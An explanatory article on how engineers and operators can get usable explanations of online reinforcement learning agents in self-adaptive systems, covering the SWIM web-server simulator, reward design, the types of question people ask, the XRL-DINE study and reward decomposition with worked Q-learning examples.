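# Explaining the decisions of online reinforcement learning agents to the engineers and operators of adaptive systems

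## Adaptive systems that learn while they run

An adaptive system is software that changes its own structure or settings while running, in response to its surroundings. For example, a cloud service may start extra servers when traffic rises. Some adaptive systems learn when to change and what to change through reinforcement learning, rather than following a rule someone wrote. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. In online reinforcement learning, this happens during live operation, so the agent's behaviour can change while people rely on it. The learned rule is often stored in a neural network that no one can read. Research on explaining these agents tries to give usable reasons for their actions to the engineers who build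 and debug the system and the operators who run it.

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) divides an adaptive system into two parts. The system logic does the ordinary work, such as serving web pages. The adaptation logic decides when and how the system should change itself.

Industry uses adaptive systems widely, but learning plays a modest part in them. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) surveyed 184 practitioners in 21 countries, 100 of whom had worked with concrete adaptive systems. When those 100 described how their systems carry out a change, scaling was the most common answer, with 36 of 83 mentions. To decide on a change, the systems mainly analysed monitoring data or compared measurements with thresholds, and learning was mentioned only 12 times. Learning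 is more prominent in research, where it has outweighed fixed rules since 2019, according to a 2020 survey by Porter and colleagues cited by Metzger, Laufer and colleagues.

### Why designers cannot write every rule in advance

A developer who writes the adaptation logic by hand has to know before the system runs which situations it will meet, since each needs a rule, and what each change will do. Developers rarely know either in full, and researchers call this gap design-time uncertainty. For instance, a developer may be sure that switching on more features slows a system down but have no good estimate of how much.

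*Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) describes an invented web application that must respond within 500 milliseconds. Its developer writes a rule that turns off the search feature when more than 1,000 people are using the site, expecting this to free enough resources, but it doesn't. The only combination of features that meets the limit keeps search on, turns off recommendations, and cuts data logging to its lowest level. Trying other combinations at random finds it on the sixth attempt. Real systems have more combinations to try. Ten optional features that can be turned on or off independently give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

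In a survey of practitioners by Weyns and colleagues, 74 people described 140 difficulties with engineering or maintaining adaptive systems. The most common was reliable or optimal design (26 mentions), followed by tuning and debugging (19), then design complexity and runtime uncertainty (17 each). Metzger, Laufer and colleagues cite the survey as evidence for design-time uncertainty. The survey's label is runtime uncertainty, but the comments in that category, about unproven heuristics and an environment whose influence is hard to guess, describe much the same problem.

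### One step of reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning moves part of the problem from design time to runtime. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state s, and selects an action a from a fixed list. The system and its surroundings then move to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. It uses the reward and the next state to update its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so an action that reduces the immediate reward can still be the right one.

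Many agents handle this by estimating action-values. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a standard method for learning these numbers:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose the agent values "add a server" in some state at 10. It adds one, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose best action has a value of 12. With γ at 0.9, this experience gives a target value of 1 + 0.9 · 12 = 11.8. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward that target, from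 10 to 10.18.

An agent has to explore as well as exploit what it has learned, because if it always took the action with the highest estimated value, it would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. The usual method is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Engineers often reduce ε as the agent learns.

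Exploration does little harm in a game, but in a live system, as Metzger, Quinton and colleagues point out, a random action may switch on every optional feature at once and degrade performance for real users. Learning is also slow. In the web-server simulation that Metzger, Laufer and colleagues use, the agent's behaviour first settled after more than 22,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of online learning in interventions for people, reports that there is often too little exploration data to learn entirely during deployment, yet changing conditions make some learning during deployment necessary, along with periodic redesign by humans. Some of an online agent's actions therefore have no explanation beyond a random draw, and the values that determine the others keep changing.

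### Where the agent sits in the control loop

Engineers commonly describe the adaptation logic with the MAPE-K reference model, a loop of four activities that share a store of knowledge (the K). The loop monitors the system and its environment, analyses the data to see whether a change is needed, plans the change and executes it. In a hand-built system, the knowledge is rules or models that developers wrote, and a developer who wonders about a decision can reread them.

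With reinforcement learning, monitoring still supplies the state and execution still carries out the action. Action selection replaces both analysis and planning, and the learned policy replaces the knowledge base. *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation* (Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues) describes a controller that also merges analysis and planning, though it uses no reinforcement learning, because finding out whether a better configuration exists already involves finding one. A learning agent decides whether to adapt, and how, by comparing action-values, with "no adaptation" as one of the actions. Leaving the system alone is therefore also a decision, and someone may ask for the reason behind it.

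The larger change is in how agents store what they learn. Early agents of this kind kept their action-values in a table with one row per state and one column per action. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues illustrate the difference between a table and a neural network with the cliff walk, a textbook exercise in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling off an edge. With the table, a reader can trace the agent's route by finding the highest-valued action for each square. A neural network trained on the same task stores its knowledge as numerical weights, and a reader cannot tell from them whether the agent has learned to avoid the cliff.

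Engineers still turn to networks because tables have limits. A table needs a finite set of states, but response times and traffic rates are continuous, and what the agent learns about one state does not carry over to similar ones. A network accepts continuous measurements and generalises between similar situations. However, it is harder to interpret than a table, and according to Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, nobody can deduce how an agent of realistic complexity decides from the sequence of states, actions and rewards alone.

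### The part that people still write

A system that learns still depends on the developer's judgement, because someone has to write the reward function, the formula that turns measurements into the number the agent learns from. If this function misstates how the owner would trade speed against cost, the agent will learn the wrong trade-off. But Metzger, Laufer and colleagues report earlier findings that a reward function modelled too closely on reality can slow learning down.

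Evidence from other fields suggests that people write these formulas with little method. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight research teams described how they designed their reward functions for self-driving cars. All eight had added up weighted terms, then adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. Of the ten publications the paper reviewed, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tests an aid for practitioners who must choose a reward function on another person's behalf. The test had 11 participants and used a small simulated world in which earlier research had found that practitioners struggle. None of this work concerns adaptive software, but the task of weighing several goals in one formula is the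 same.

### SWIM, a simulated web application

Much of the research on explaining adaptive systems uses SWIM, a web server simulator that Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan introduced in *SWIM: An Exemplar for Evaluation and Comparison of Self-Adaptation Approaches for Web Applications*. Experiments on real web servers are costly to set up, slow to run, and impossible to repeat under exactly the same conditions. With SWIM, a laptop can simulate 18 hours of traffic on 60 servers, roughly 29 million requests, in about five minutes.

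In the simulated application, a load balancer distributes incoming requests among web servers, and a database supplies the content. Its two adjustable settings are the number of servers and the dimmer, a value between 0 and 1 that sets the proportion of responses with optional content, such as product recommendations. Optional content earns money but takes computing power. Researchers still use SWIM as a test system. *POLARIS* (2025) controls it with language-model agents, and *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) uses a method from control engineering.

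In *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) attached a reinforcement learning agent to SWIM to test their explanation tool, XRL-DINE. The main measurements are the arrival rate of requests, the throughput and the response time. The tool's dashboard displays twelve variables in total, including the number of active servers, the current dimmer value, server utilisation and whether a new server is still booting. The agent has five actions, and their direct effects on its three goals follow from how SWIM works and from the reward formulas.

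| Action | User satisfaction | Revenue | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Server | better, once the server has booted | no direct effect | worse |
| Remove Server | worse if the remaining servers are busy | no direct effect | better |
| Increase Dimmer | worse if the servers are busy | better | no direct effect |
| Decrease Dimmer | better, without delay | worse | no direct effect |
| No Adaptation | no direct effect | no direct effect | no direct effect |

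A new server takes time to boot (60 seconds in the *POLARIS* experiments), while changing the dimmer takes effect immediately. Feit and colleagues note that an agent might favour the dimmer for that reason alone.

The reward has three named parts, or reward channels, one for each goal, and keeping them apart later makes it possible to explain decisions in terms of goals. The total is a weighted sum:

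R(total) = 4 · R(user satisfaction) + 2 · R(revenue) + 1 · R(costs)

User satisfaction depends only on the average latency x, the time a user waits for a response (SWIM works in seconds):

- R(user satisfaction) = 0.5, if x is at most 0.02
- R(user satisfaction) = 0.5 − (x − 0.02) / 0.98, if x lies between 0.02 and 1
- R(user satisfaction) = −0.5 − (x − 1) / 20, if x is 1 or more

A nearly instant response therefore scores 0.5, and the score falls in a straight line to −0.5 at one second. After that it falls far more slowly, reaching only −0.6 at three seconds, so when a site is already very slow, a modest improvement adds little to the agent's satisfaction score.

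Revenue is the number of requests in a time step multiplied by the average earnings per request:

R(revenue) = τ · λ · (d · R_O + (1 − d) · R_M)

Here τ is the length of the time step, λ is the average arrival rate and d is the dimmer value. R_O is the reward for a response with optional content, and R_M is the smaller reward for one without. The formula does not include the number of servers, so an extra server can raise revenue only later and indirectly, by adding capacity that allows the dimmer to be turned up again. An action-value can include that benefit because it covers future rewards as well as the next one.

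Costs are the price of the servers in use, with a minus sign:

R(costs) = −(τ · c · s)

In this formula, c is the cost of one server per unit of time and s is the number of servers. Every action except No Adaptation also carries a penalty of 0.1, which accounts for the computing effort of a change and discourages the agent from making changes constantly. A separate fixed penalty deters illegal actions.

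Feit and colleagues chose the weights 4, 2 and 1 by experiment. Their first criterion was that no channel should dominate so heavily that the others have no influence on the agent's choices, because their explanation method assumes a real trade-off between goals. Their second was to stay close to the original utility function, the formula for how well the system is doing. That function, which comes from Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, instead ranks the goals in strict order: acceptable response time, then as much optional content as possible, then low cost. Savings on servers do not increase utility until optional content is at its maximum.

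The weighted sum drops that ranking, and this shows in the agent's behaviour. In the main scenario that Feit and colleagues examine, the agent reduces the servers from ten to eight and the dimmer from 0.1 to 0 while requests rise. It gives up optional content to save on servers, a trade that the original requirements rule out. Whether this is a bug depends on which version of the goals the owner had in mind, and an engineer would first have to notice the trade.

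### Why engineers and operators want reasons

For engineers, an explanation is mainly a debugging aid. It can help them distinguish a poor reward function from insufficient training, or from a sound decision that only looks strange. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) lists verification and debugging as developers' reasons for wanting explanations. It adds that experts tend to distrust opaque systems, and that laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation may call for explanations on grounds of fairness.

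Operators have a more immediate need, because many of them share control with the software. Among the 100 experienced practitioners in the survey by Weyns and colleagues, 19 worked mostly with fully automated solutions, 31 with semi-automated ones and 47 with a mixture. Some described changes that an engineer must approve first. An operator in that position has to accept, correct or override a particular decision, sometimes quickly, and cannot wait for a revised reward function.

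The same practitioners said they come to trust their systems mainly through extensive testing (58 mentions), followed by runtime monitoring and alerts (27) and human supervision (22). Testing before release gives somewhat less assurance when the agent keeps learning afterwards, so monitoring and supervision matter more, and a supervisor who cannot tell why the agent acted has little basis for judging the action. A few respondents already named loss of trust or control (four mentions) and systems that are harder to understand or repair (three) among the risks they had faced. These counts are small and concern adaptive systems in general, most of which still run on rules that people can look up.

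Existing explanation methods serve engineers better than operators. Gajcin and colleagues observe that many of them target developers, with low-level visualisations or simplified approximations of the whole policy that take technical expertise to read. An engineer with an afternoon to spare can use these explanations, but an operator who has a minute to decide whether to stop the agent from removing a server probably cannot.

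## Finding out which questions people ask

People looking at the same event can want different things explained. Suppose SWIM's agent removes a server while traffic is rising. The operator may want to know whether response times are still acceptable. An engineer may ask why the agent didn't lower the dimmer instead, and the site's owner may ask whether slower pages are worth the money saved. A tool built to answer the engineer's question is of little use to the other two, so a team should find out what its users ask before deciding what to build. Most of the evidence about what people ask comes from outside adaptive systems, including some from people watching video games.

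### Five types of question

The usual classification comes from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who studied context-aware applications. These are programs that sense a person's circumstances and act on them unprompted, such as a phone that silences itself during a meeting. With examples from SWIM, the types are:

- What did the system do, or what state is it in? (How many servers are running?)
- Why did it do that? (Why did the agent remove a server?)
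- Why didn't it do something else? (Why didn't it lower the dimmer?)
- What if circumstances were different? (What would it do if traffic doubled?)
- How can I get it to do something? (How can I get it to keep the optional content?)

A tool needs different things to answer each type of question. A log of states and actions is enough for a what question. Why and why-not questions require information from inside the agent, such as its action-values for the chosen and rejected actions. For a what-if question, the tool has to present the agent with a situation that has not occurred. For a how-to question, it has to work backward from the action a person wants to the circumstances or settings that would produce it.

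Lim and Dey measured the demand for each type in *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), using scenarios about four applications. In their first experiment, they collected the kinds of information people wanted. In the second, they asked people which types they would want and whether they would find them satisfying. According to *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), "why" was the type most in demand, requested by about 48 of 250 participants (19%).

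Lim, Dey and Avrahami's *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009) tested which types of explanation help people, which may differ from the types they ask for most. In a controlled experiment, more than 200 participants saw examples of a system at work, together with automatically generated explanations. The study compared why, why-not, what-if and how-to explanations by testing how well participants understood the system. Why explanations led to better understanding and more trust. Why-not explanations led to lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately. Citing Lim and Dey's work, Dodge and colleagues say that why-not answers take more mental effort to follow than why answers.

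These results apply only partly to adaptive systems. The systems in the controlled experiment used decision trees, so the answer to a "why" question could be a short chain of conditions, such as a reading being above one threshold and below another. An agent that weighs rewards over many future steps has no such chain. It also makes a long sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces in the next.

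### What viewers of a game-playing agent ask

Strategy games are sequential too. In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies at the same time and fight until one loses. Professionals often make several hundred actions a minute. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) recorded what people asked while trying to understand one of the players. They recruited 20 students who knew the game, excluding anyone studying computer science, and had them watch a 16-minute match in pairs. The researchers told the pairs that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both players were human professionals because the team could find no program that played well enough. The pairs talked aloud as they watched, and could pause, rewind and inspect anything on the map.

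Dodge and colleagues studied how professional commentators explain such matches. They took 1,024 explanations from 16 commentators across ten professional games and sorted them by the question each one implicitly answered. Both teams used Lim and Dey's question types and added a category for judging whether an action was good. In their version, "how to" covers rules and general strategy.

| Type of question | Asked by viewers (202 questions) | Answered by commentators (1,024 explanations) |
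|---|---|---|
| What | 148 (73%) | 595 (58%) |
| What could happen | 16 (8%) | 376 (37%) |
| How to | 9 (4%) | 233 (23%) |
| How good was that action | 8 (4%) | 112 (11%) |
| Why did | 14 (7%) | 27 (3%) |
| Why didn't | 7 (3%) | 6 (1%) |

The commentators' percentages add up to more than 100 because one explanation could answer several questions.

Only about a tenth of the viewers' questions were "why" or "why not" questions. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and two other pairs asked one each, but the result holds without the two pairs that asked the most. Of the other 62 questions, 45 (73%) were "what" questions and five (8%) were "why" or "why not" questions. The two pairs that asked the most also took the longest, at 55 and 61 minutes against an average of about 34, and rewound the most, so the number of questions people ask may depend partly on how much time they take.

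The what questions went beyond requests for a running commentary. In 21, viewers asked for details of what a player had or was producing. One pair moved through the display seven times to find out whether a player was building anything new. Another 15 questions were about the past, such as when a player had started a certain building, and 12 were general questions about what was going on. For an operator of an adaptive system, the equivalent questions would be whether a server is still booting, when the dimmer last changed, and whether the system is recovering or getting worse. SWIM has far fewer things to keep track of than StarCraft, so what questions might make up a smaller share there, though this might not be true of a large cluster of machines.

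Lim and Dey had reported that people want reasons more often when a system behaves unexpectedly, and the StarCraft study found a similar pattern. About half of the why and why-didn't questions came from viewers seeing something unexpected or not seeing something they expected. One viewer noticed a large army standing in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent it. Two pairs who asked no why or why-didn't questions remarked that the player was doing the standard things.

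Watching people to learn their questions can miss important ones, because viewers have to notice an event to be surprised by it and ask about it. Penney and colleagues found that participants missed events that mattered to them, including a new building and a cancelled one, because too much was happening at once. In the SWIM scenario from Feit and colleagues, the agent lowers the dimmer and removes servers over several steps. An operator who misses these changes won't ask about them, even if the owner would want to know.

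### Why commentators rarely explain why

Reasons were even rarer in the commentators' explanations than in the viewers' questions, and Dodge and colleagues offer two interpretations. The audience may have known enough to expect most of what it saw, and so needed few reasons, or it may have wanted reasons that the commentators had no time to give. To explain why a player did something, a commentator has to connect an earlier event to a present action, and often to a future aim, while the match continues. The recordings show commentators interrupting themselves and each other when something new happened.

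The two readings lead to different designs. If experienced people don't need reasons for ordinary decisions, a tool can leave most decisions unexplained. If they want reasons but lack the time to take them in, the tool should give shorter ones. The data cannot show which reading is correct, because commentators cannot hear their audience, so what they choose to say is only indirect evidence of what viewers want to know.

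The commentators did find simpler substitutes for a full explanation of why a player did something. One was to say what the player was doing and what could come of it. Another was to state a general rule. When a commentator says that a player facing a certain threat needs to produce more fighters, which leaves fewer workers, the audience learns why the player isn't making workers without hearing a history of the match. For SWIM, such a rule might be "when traffic rises this fast, the agent lowers the dimmer first". This suits an operator because it takes only a few seconds to read. But commentators can draw on their knowledge of good play, while a rule about a learned policy is only as reliable as the check that the agent actually follows it.

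Commentators also wanted different information at different moments. They kept the list of actions in progress on screen almost all the time. Of 13 visits to displays of past performance, ten came shortly after a fight ended. They also switched to a single player's view 36 times, 29 of them to judge what that player had learned by scouting. This points to a question the five types don't single out, namely what the agent could see when it decided. An operator may know about a marketing campaign or a planned maintenance window that isn't in the agent's state, so a decision that looks foolish to the operator may be reasonable given the measurements the agent had.

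### Questions about the whole policy, the past and the goal

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual tool for people without training in reinforcement learning. To design it, the team corresponded with and surveyed three reinforcement learning researchers, each with at least four years' experience, and reviewed recent papers. They drew four requirements from this work: users should be able to see an overview of the states and the agent's policy, inspect a single state, ask the agent questions, and choose among explanations so that they don't receive every reason at once.

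The tool answers three questions: why the agent took this action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes this action. Mishra and colleagues chose the first two because Lim and colleagues had found them the most common, and the third because earlier papers on explaining policies treated it as important. The tool's preference for "why" therefore rests partly on the experiments with context-aware applications. The new evidence is three experts' views about what non-experts need. Mishra and colleagues also interviewed practitioners, but to assess the finished tool.

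"When" is still a useful addition because it concerns the policy as a whole. An engineer who asks when the agent removes servers wants to know the range of states in which it does so, which an explanation of a single removal can't provide. The question also suits an agent that keeps learning, because the answer may change from week to week, and a different answer could alert an engineer to a change in behaviour.

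Agents that learn from reward raise further questions that simple classifiers do not. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out two differences. A classifier treats each input separately, whereas an agent's current state depends on what it did before, so a question about the present can become a question about the agent's earlier actions. For example, if response times are poor now, the reason may be a server the agent removed several steps ago. The agent also pursues a reward, and the people affected by its actions may not know which aim is guiding it at a given moment.

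Dazeley and colleagues arrange explanations in levels. The lowest level covers the agent's immediate reaction to its input. The next levels cover, in order, the agent's current goal, what it expects other actors to do, and how it has adjusted to what others expect of it. They place most research on explainable AI at the lowest level. For a single agent controlling SWIM, the first two levels cover most of what anyone could ask. The third becomes relevant when several agents control parts of one system. For example, one agent may remove a server because it expects another to take over some of the load.

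What-if questions can also be about the future or the past. Gajcin and colleagues have separate methods for "What could change in the future for a different decision?" and "What needed to be different in the past?" An answer to the first helps an operator who wants the agent to add a server soon, while an engineer reconstructing last night's outage needs an answer to the second. They also use a changed situation to answer a plain why question, so the wording of a question doesn't fully determine the form of its answer. For example, someone who asks why the agent added a server might be satisfied to learn that it would have done nothing with 10% less traffic.

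### The questions put to engineers in the XRL-DINE study

The closest evidence from adaptive systems is the user study by Metzger and colleagues, in which 54 software engineers from universities and industry used the XRL-DINE dashboard to answer questions about SWIM's agent. The participants took the role of an engineer trying to understand its decisions, and examined an excerpt of 21 time steps. Their eight tasks were single-choice questions in three groups, which covered the following ground:

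- The state of the system: why is it in this state? Which of the agent's decisions changed the system, and which left it as it was?
- A particular decision: why did the agent decide this at this time step? How certain was it, and what else might it have done?
- The goals: which overall goal is the agent pursuing, and which sub-goal? Which sub-goals might the alternative decisions have served?

For questions in the first group, a person tracing how the system came to have eight servers has to pick out the decisions that altered it, because every time step contains a decision, even if that decision is "no adaptation". In the second group, asking how certain the agent was tells an engineer more than asking only why it chose an action. The engineer may see no great mistake in a choice between two actions with nearly equal values, but a confident choice of a bad action suggests a problem in the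 reward function or the training. The third group concerns the trade-off between user satisfaction, revenue and costs. Metzger and colleagues withheld the reward function from participants so that they would have to work out the goals from the dashboard rather than read off the weights.

These are sensible questions for debugging, but Metzger and colleagues wrote the tasks to cover what XRL-DINE can answer rather than collecting them from engineers or operators at work. They then refined the wording after trying the tasks out on five researchers. Participants had to pick the right answer to each question they were given, and the open questions near the end asked about problems with the descriptions and the dashboard and about ways to improve it. Their performance on the tasks is therefore evidence of whether people can use the tool for its intended purposes, not of how often those purposes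 arise.

The tasks also could not include questions that the tool cannot answer. The StarCraft studies suggest which questions might be missing. "What could happen" was the second most common type among both viewers and commentators, yet none of the three groups includes a question about what the system will do next or what would follow if an operator overruled the agent. None includes a question about whether a decision was good, which is close to what an operator must decide when approving or rejecting a change. An online agent also raises the question of whether an action was a deliberate choice or random exploration.

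Tool builders run this risk in other fields too. Dazeley and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' argument that AI researchers usually design explanations from their own perspective, so most of these explanations resemble debugging aids. XRL-DINE is partly meant to be a debugging aid, since its users are engineers. This becomes a problem if someone uses the same list of questions to specify explanations for a control room.

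### What a good answer has to be like

According to Metzger and colleagues' summary, Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation across several disciplines concludes that explanations should be contrastive, selective, causal and conversational. These requirements concern the form of an answer more than the subject of the question, but they also affect how to listen to the question.

Why-questions are usually contrastive, meaning that the person asking wants to know why one thing happened instead of another. People often leave the alternative unstated. "Why did the agent remove a server?" could mean "rather than doing nothing", "rather than lowering the dimmer" or "rather than waiting until traffic fell", and each version has a different answer. One of the StarCraft viewers asked why a player needed so many units of one kind, presumably rather than fewer. The low count of explicit why-didn't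 questions in that study may therefore understate how often people had an alternative in mind.

An explanation is selective if it picks out a few of the many causes that contributed. For a single decision in SWIM, five actions and three reward channels already give 15 action-values, and the dashboard shows twelve variables as well. A complete list would be accurate, but few people would read it all. Which causes to keep depends largely on which alternative the operator expected. If the operator expected the agent to lower the dimmer, the explanation can leave out the values for Add Server.

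The causal requirement reflects the finding that the true causes of an event explain it better than statistical relationships do. If an agent tends to remove servers in the evening, it may be responding to the drop in traffic at that time rather than to the hour. An explanation that mentions the hour would then mislead an operator on an evening with heavy traffic.

Finally, explanation is a conversation in which people ask, hear an answer and ask again. The person explaining can also ask what the other one expected, which can bring out the unspoken alternative. Chatbots are one way to offer such a conversation, and *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023) applies the idea to agents much like SWIM's.

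By Metzger and colleagues' own assessment, XRL-DINE meets the first two requirements and does not yet meet the other two.

### Whom explanations serve

Metzger and colleagues write in their abstract that an adaptive system's engineers, the companies that provide it and its users all need explanations of it, but they tested only engineers in their study.

Researchers often fail to serve the audiences they name. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies, chosen from 507 search results, to find systems that explain themselves, meaning that they generate and present explanations of their own behaviour at runtime. Only 24 studies qualified. This strict definition excludes methods that only rank the inputs by importance because, they argue, the user still has to work out the reason. They still had to apply it with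 some leniency, because many of the 24 are mainly concepts or small prototypes.

Tailoring explanations to different people is often planned but not yet built. MAB-EX, one of the better-known designs, extends the monitoring loop of an adaptive system with steps that build an explanation and present it in a form and level of detail that suit the recipient. It is only partly implemented. In at least four other designs in the review, adaptation to different audiences is also still only planned. Systems that do address a particular audience can have quite a narrow one, such as biomedical professionals studying how proteins interact.

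Beyer and colleagues also distinguish between explanations given during the behaviour, shortly afterwards, and in a later investigation. An operator deciding whether to stop a server removal needs the first kind, while an engineer looking into an outage can wait for the last. Two people who ask the same question may therefore need different answers.

### A procedure for collecting questions

None of these studies recorded the questions of operators running an adaptive system. A team with access to such operators can collect their questions using the StarCraft study's method. Sessions in that study took about twice as long as the recording they were based on, so the method takes a modest amount of time.

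1. Recruit operators and engineers separately. For each person, note what they can actually do about a decision, such as approve it, override it or retrain the agent.
2. Prepare recordings of the system that include ordinary periods, surprising decisions and long stretches of "no adaptation". Show them on the monitoring display people already use. Leave the explanation tool out, because it would suggest its own questions.
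3. Let people watch in pairs and talk aloud, once at live speed and once with the freedom to pause and rewind. If why questions appear mainly in the second viewing, lack of time was holding them back, which would favour the second of Dodge and colleagues' two readings.
4. Write down each question word for word, along with the moment that prompted it. Then ask what the person had expected to happen, what they would do with an answer, and how soon they would need it.
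5. Afterwards, point out important decisions that nobody mentioned and ask whether people would have wanted to know about them.
6. Sort the questions by type. Dodge and colleagues had two researchers independently sort about a third of the material, checked that they agreed (the measure was 80%), and then divided the rest. Keep a category for questions that fit no type, and count how many people asked each type as well as how often it came up, so that one talkative pair cannot decide the design.
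7. Compare the result with what the agent and its tools can answer, and keep the questions that have no answer yet. Repeat the exercise when the agent's behaviour has changed noticeably.

The table below lists the kind of answer each question in this section needs. Two of the questions need information from outside the agent. An action-value predicts total reward, so an operator cannot use it to predict the response time in five minutes. The agent's preference for an action shows only that the action suits the reward function, which may not match what the owner wants.

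| Question | Example from SWIM | Kind of answer it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Is a server still booting? | Current measurements and actions in progress |
| Why is the system in this state? | Why are there eight servers when there were ten? | A history that separates the agent's changes from changes in traffic |
| What could the agent see? | Did it know about the planned maintenance? | The state the agent received at that moment |
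| Why this action and not that one? | Why No Adaptation and not Add Server? | A comparison of the two actions' values |
| How certain was the agent? | Was it a close decision? | The distance to the next-best action, and whether the action was a random exploratory one |
| What would have changed the decision? | How much more traffic would have made it add a server? | A changed situation in which the agent acts differently |
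| Which goal is it pursuing? | Is it protecting response time or saving money? | Action-values for each reward channel |
| When does it do this? | When does it remove servers? | A summary of the policy over many states |
| What could happen next? | What if I block this removal? | A forecast from a simulator or a model of the system |
| Was that a good decision? | Should it have given up optional content? | A judgement against the owner's goals |
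| How can I get a different result? | How do I make it keep optional content? | A change to the reward function or the limits on the agent, followed by a test |

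## Building the agent so that its decisions can be explained

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does not produce several of these answers. It computes one action-value per action, which combines satisfaction, revenue and costs, and engineers cannot recover the separate amounts from the total. It also does not predict the next state. Before training, an engineer therefore has to decide how to divide the reward, what to log, and whether to train a model of the system alongside the agent.

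### One sub-agent per goal

Researchers were dividing agents by goal long before anyone used the division for explanation. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each sub-agent its own reward function and had a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest sum of action-values. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, saw that if each part of the reward means something to people, the parts of an action-value show what the agent expects to gain and lose. XRL-DINE builds on their method. For SWIM, it works as follows:

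1. The environment returns a list of rewards, one per channel, instead of a single number. Feit and colleagues had to modify OpenAI Gym, a widely used interface between agents and environments, to allow this.
2. For each channel c, a sub-agent learns its own action-values, Q_c(s, a).
3. The overall agent adds these up for each action: Q(s, a) = Q_satisfaction(s, a) + Q_revenue(s, a) + Q_costs(s, a).
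4. It takes the action with the highest sum, except when it explores.

The addition is exact, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each channel's reward can be any function of the measurements, including SWIM's nonlinear latency curve, as long as the total is a weighted sum of the channels. A strict ranking of goals, like the one in SWIM's original utility function, is harder to divide into channels.

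The weights can sit inside the channel rewards or outside the sub-agents. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep them outside, so an engineer can change a weight without changing what the sub-agents learn. But they warn that the channel values still describe the current policy. An engineer who doubles the weight on revenue can see how the current policy would score, but not how the agent would behave after retraining.

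### Which next action the sub-agents learn from

Ordinary Q-learning updates an action-value using the value of the best next action. With several sub-agents, "best" becomes ambiguous, because the best next action for revenue may be the worst one for costs. Juozapaitis and colleagues' rule is that every sub-agent uses the action the overall agent would choose. The overall agent first finds that action, a⁺, in the next state s′:

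a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest sum of Q_c(s′, a′) over all channels

Each sub-agent then updates its own estimate with its own reward r_c:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α · (r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a))

Suppose SWIM's agent has just removed a server. For brevity, this example gives it only three possible next actions. The values below are invented and already include the weights.

| Possible next action | User satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Sum |
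|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease Dimmer | 7 | 2 | −5 | 4 |
| Add Server | 6 | 5 | −8 | 3 |
| Remove Server | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

The overall agent would choose Decrease Dimmer, so all three sub-agents learn from the first row. The table below shows how the estimates for the removal change with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. Its last column shows the result if each sub-agent had used its own best next action instead.

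| Channel | Old value | Reward | Target | New value | New value with own best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 5 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 · 7 = 7.3 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Revenue | 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8 | 2.98 | 3.25 |
| Costs | −4 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 · (−5) = −5.5 | −4.15 | −3.97 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.06 | 4.51 |

In the last column, the revenue estimate assumes that the agent will add a server next, while the costs estimate assumes that it will remove another. The agent cannot do both, so the sum rises too far and the revenue estimate moves in the wrong direction. An explanation based on these numbers would credit the removal with revenue from a server that the overall agent will not add.

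The mistake can also ruin the agent's behaviour. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can wait or go to one of two goals, either of which ends the run. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, pursuing either goal has a value of 1. Waiting has a value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each sub-agent calculates its value as if its own goal comes next. The agent therefore waits forever and earns nothing. With two equal goals, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5, and engineers usually set γ well above that.

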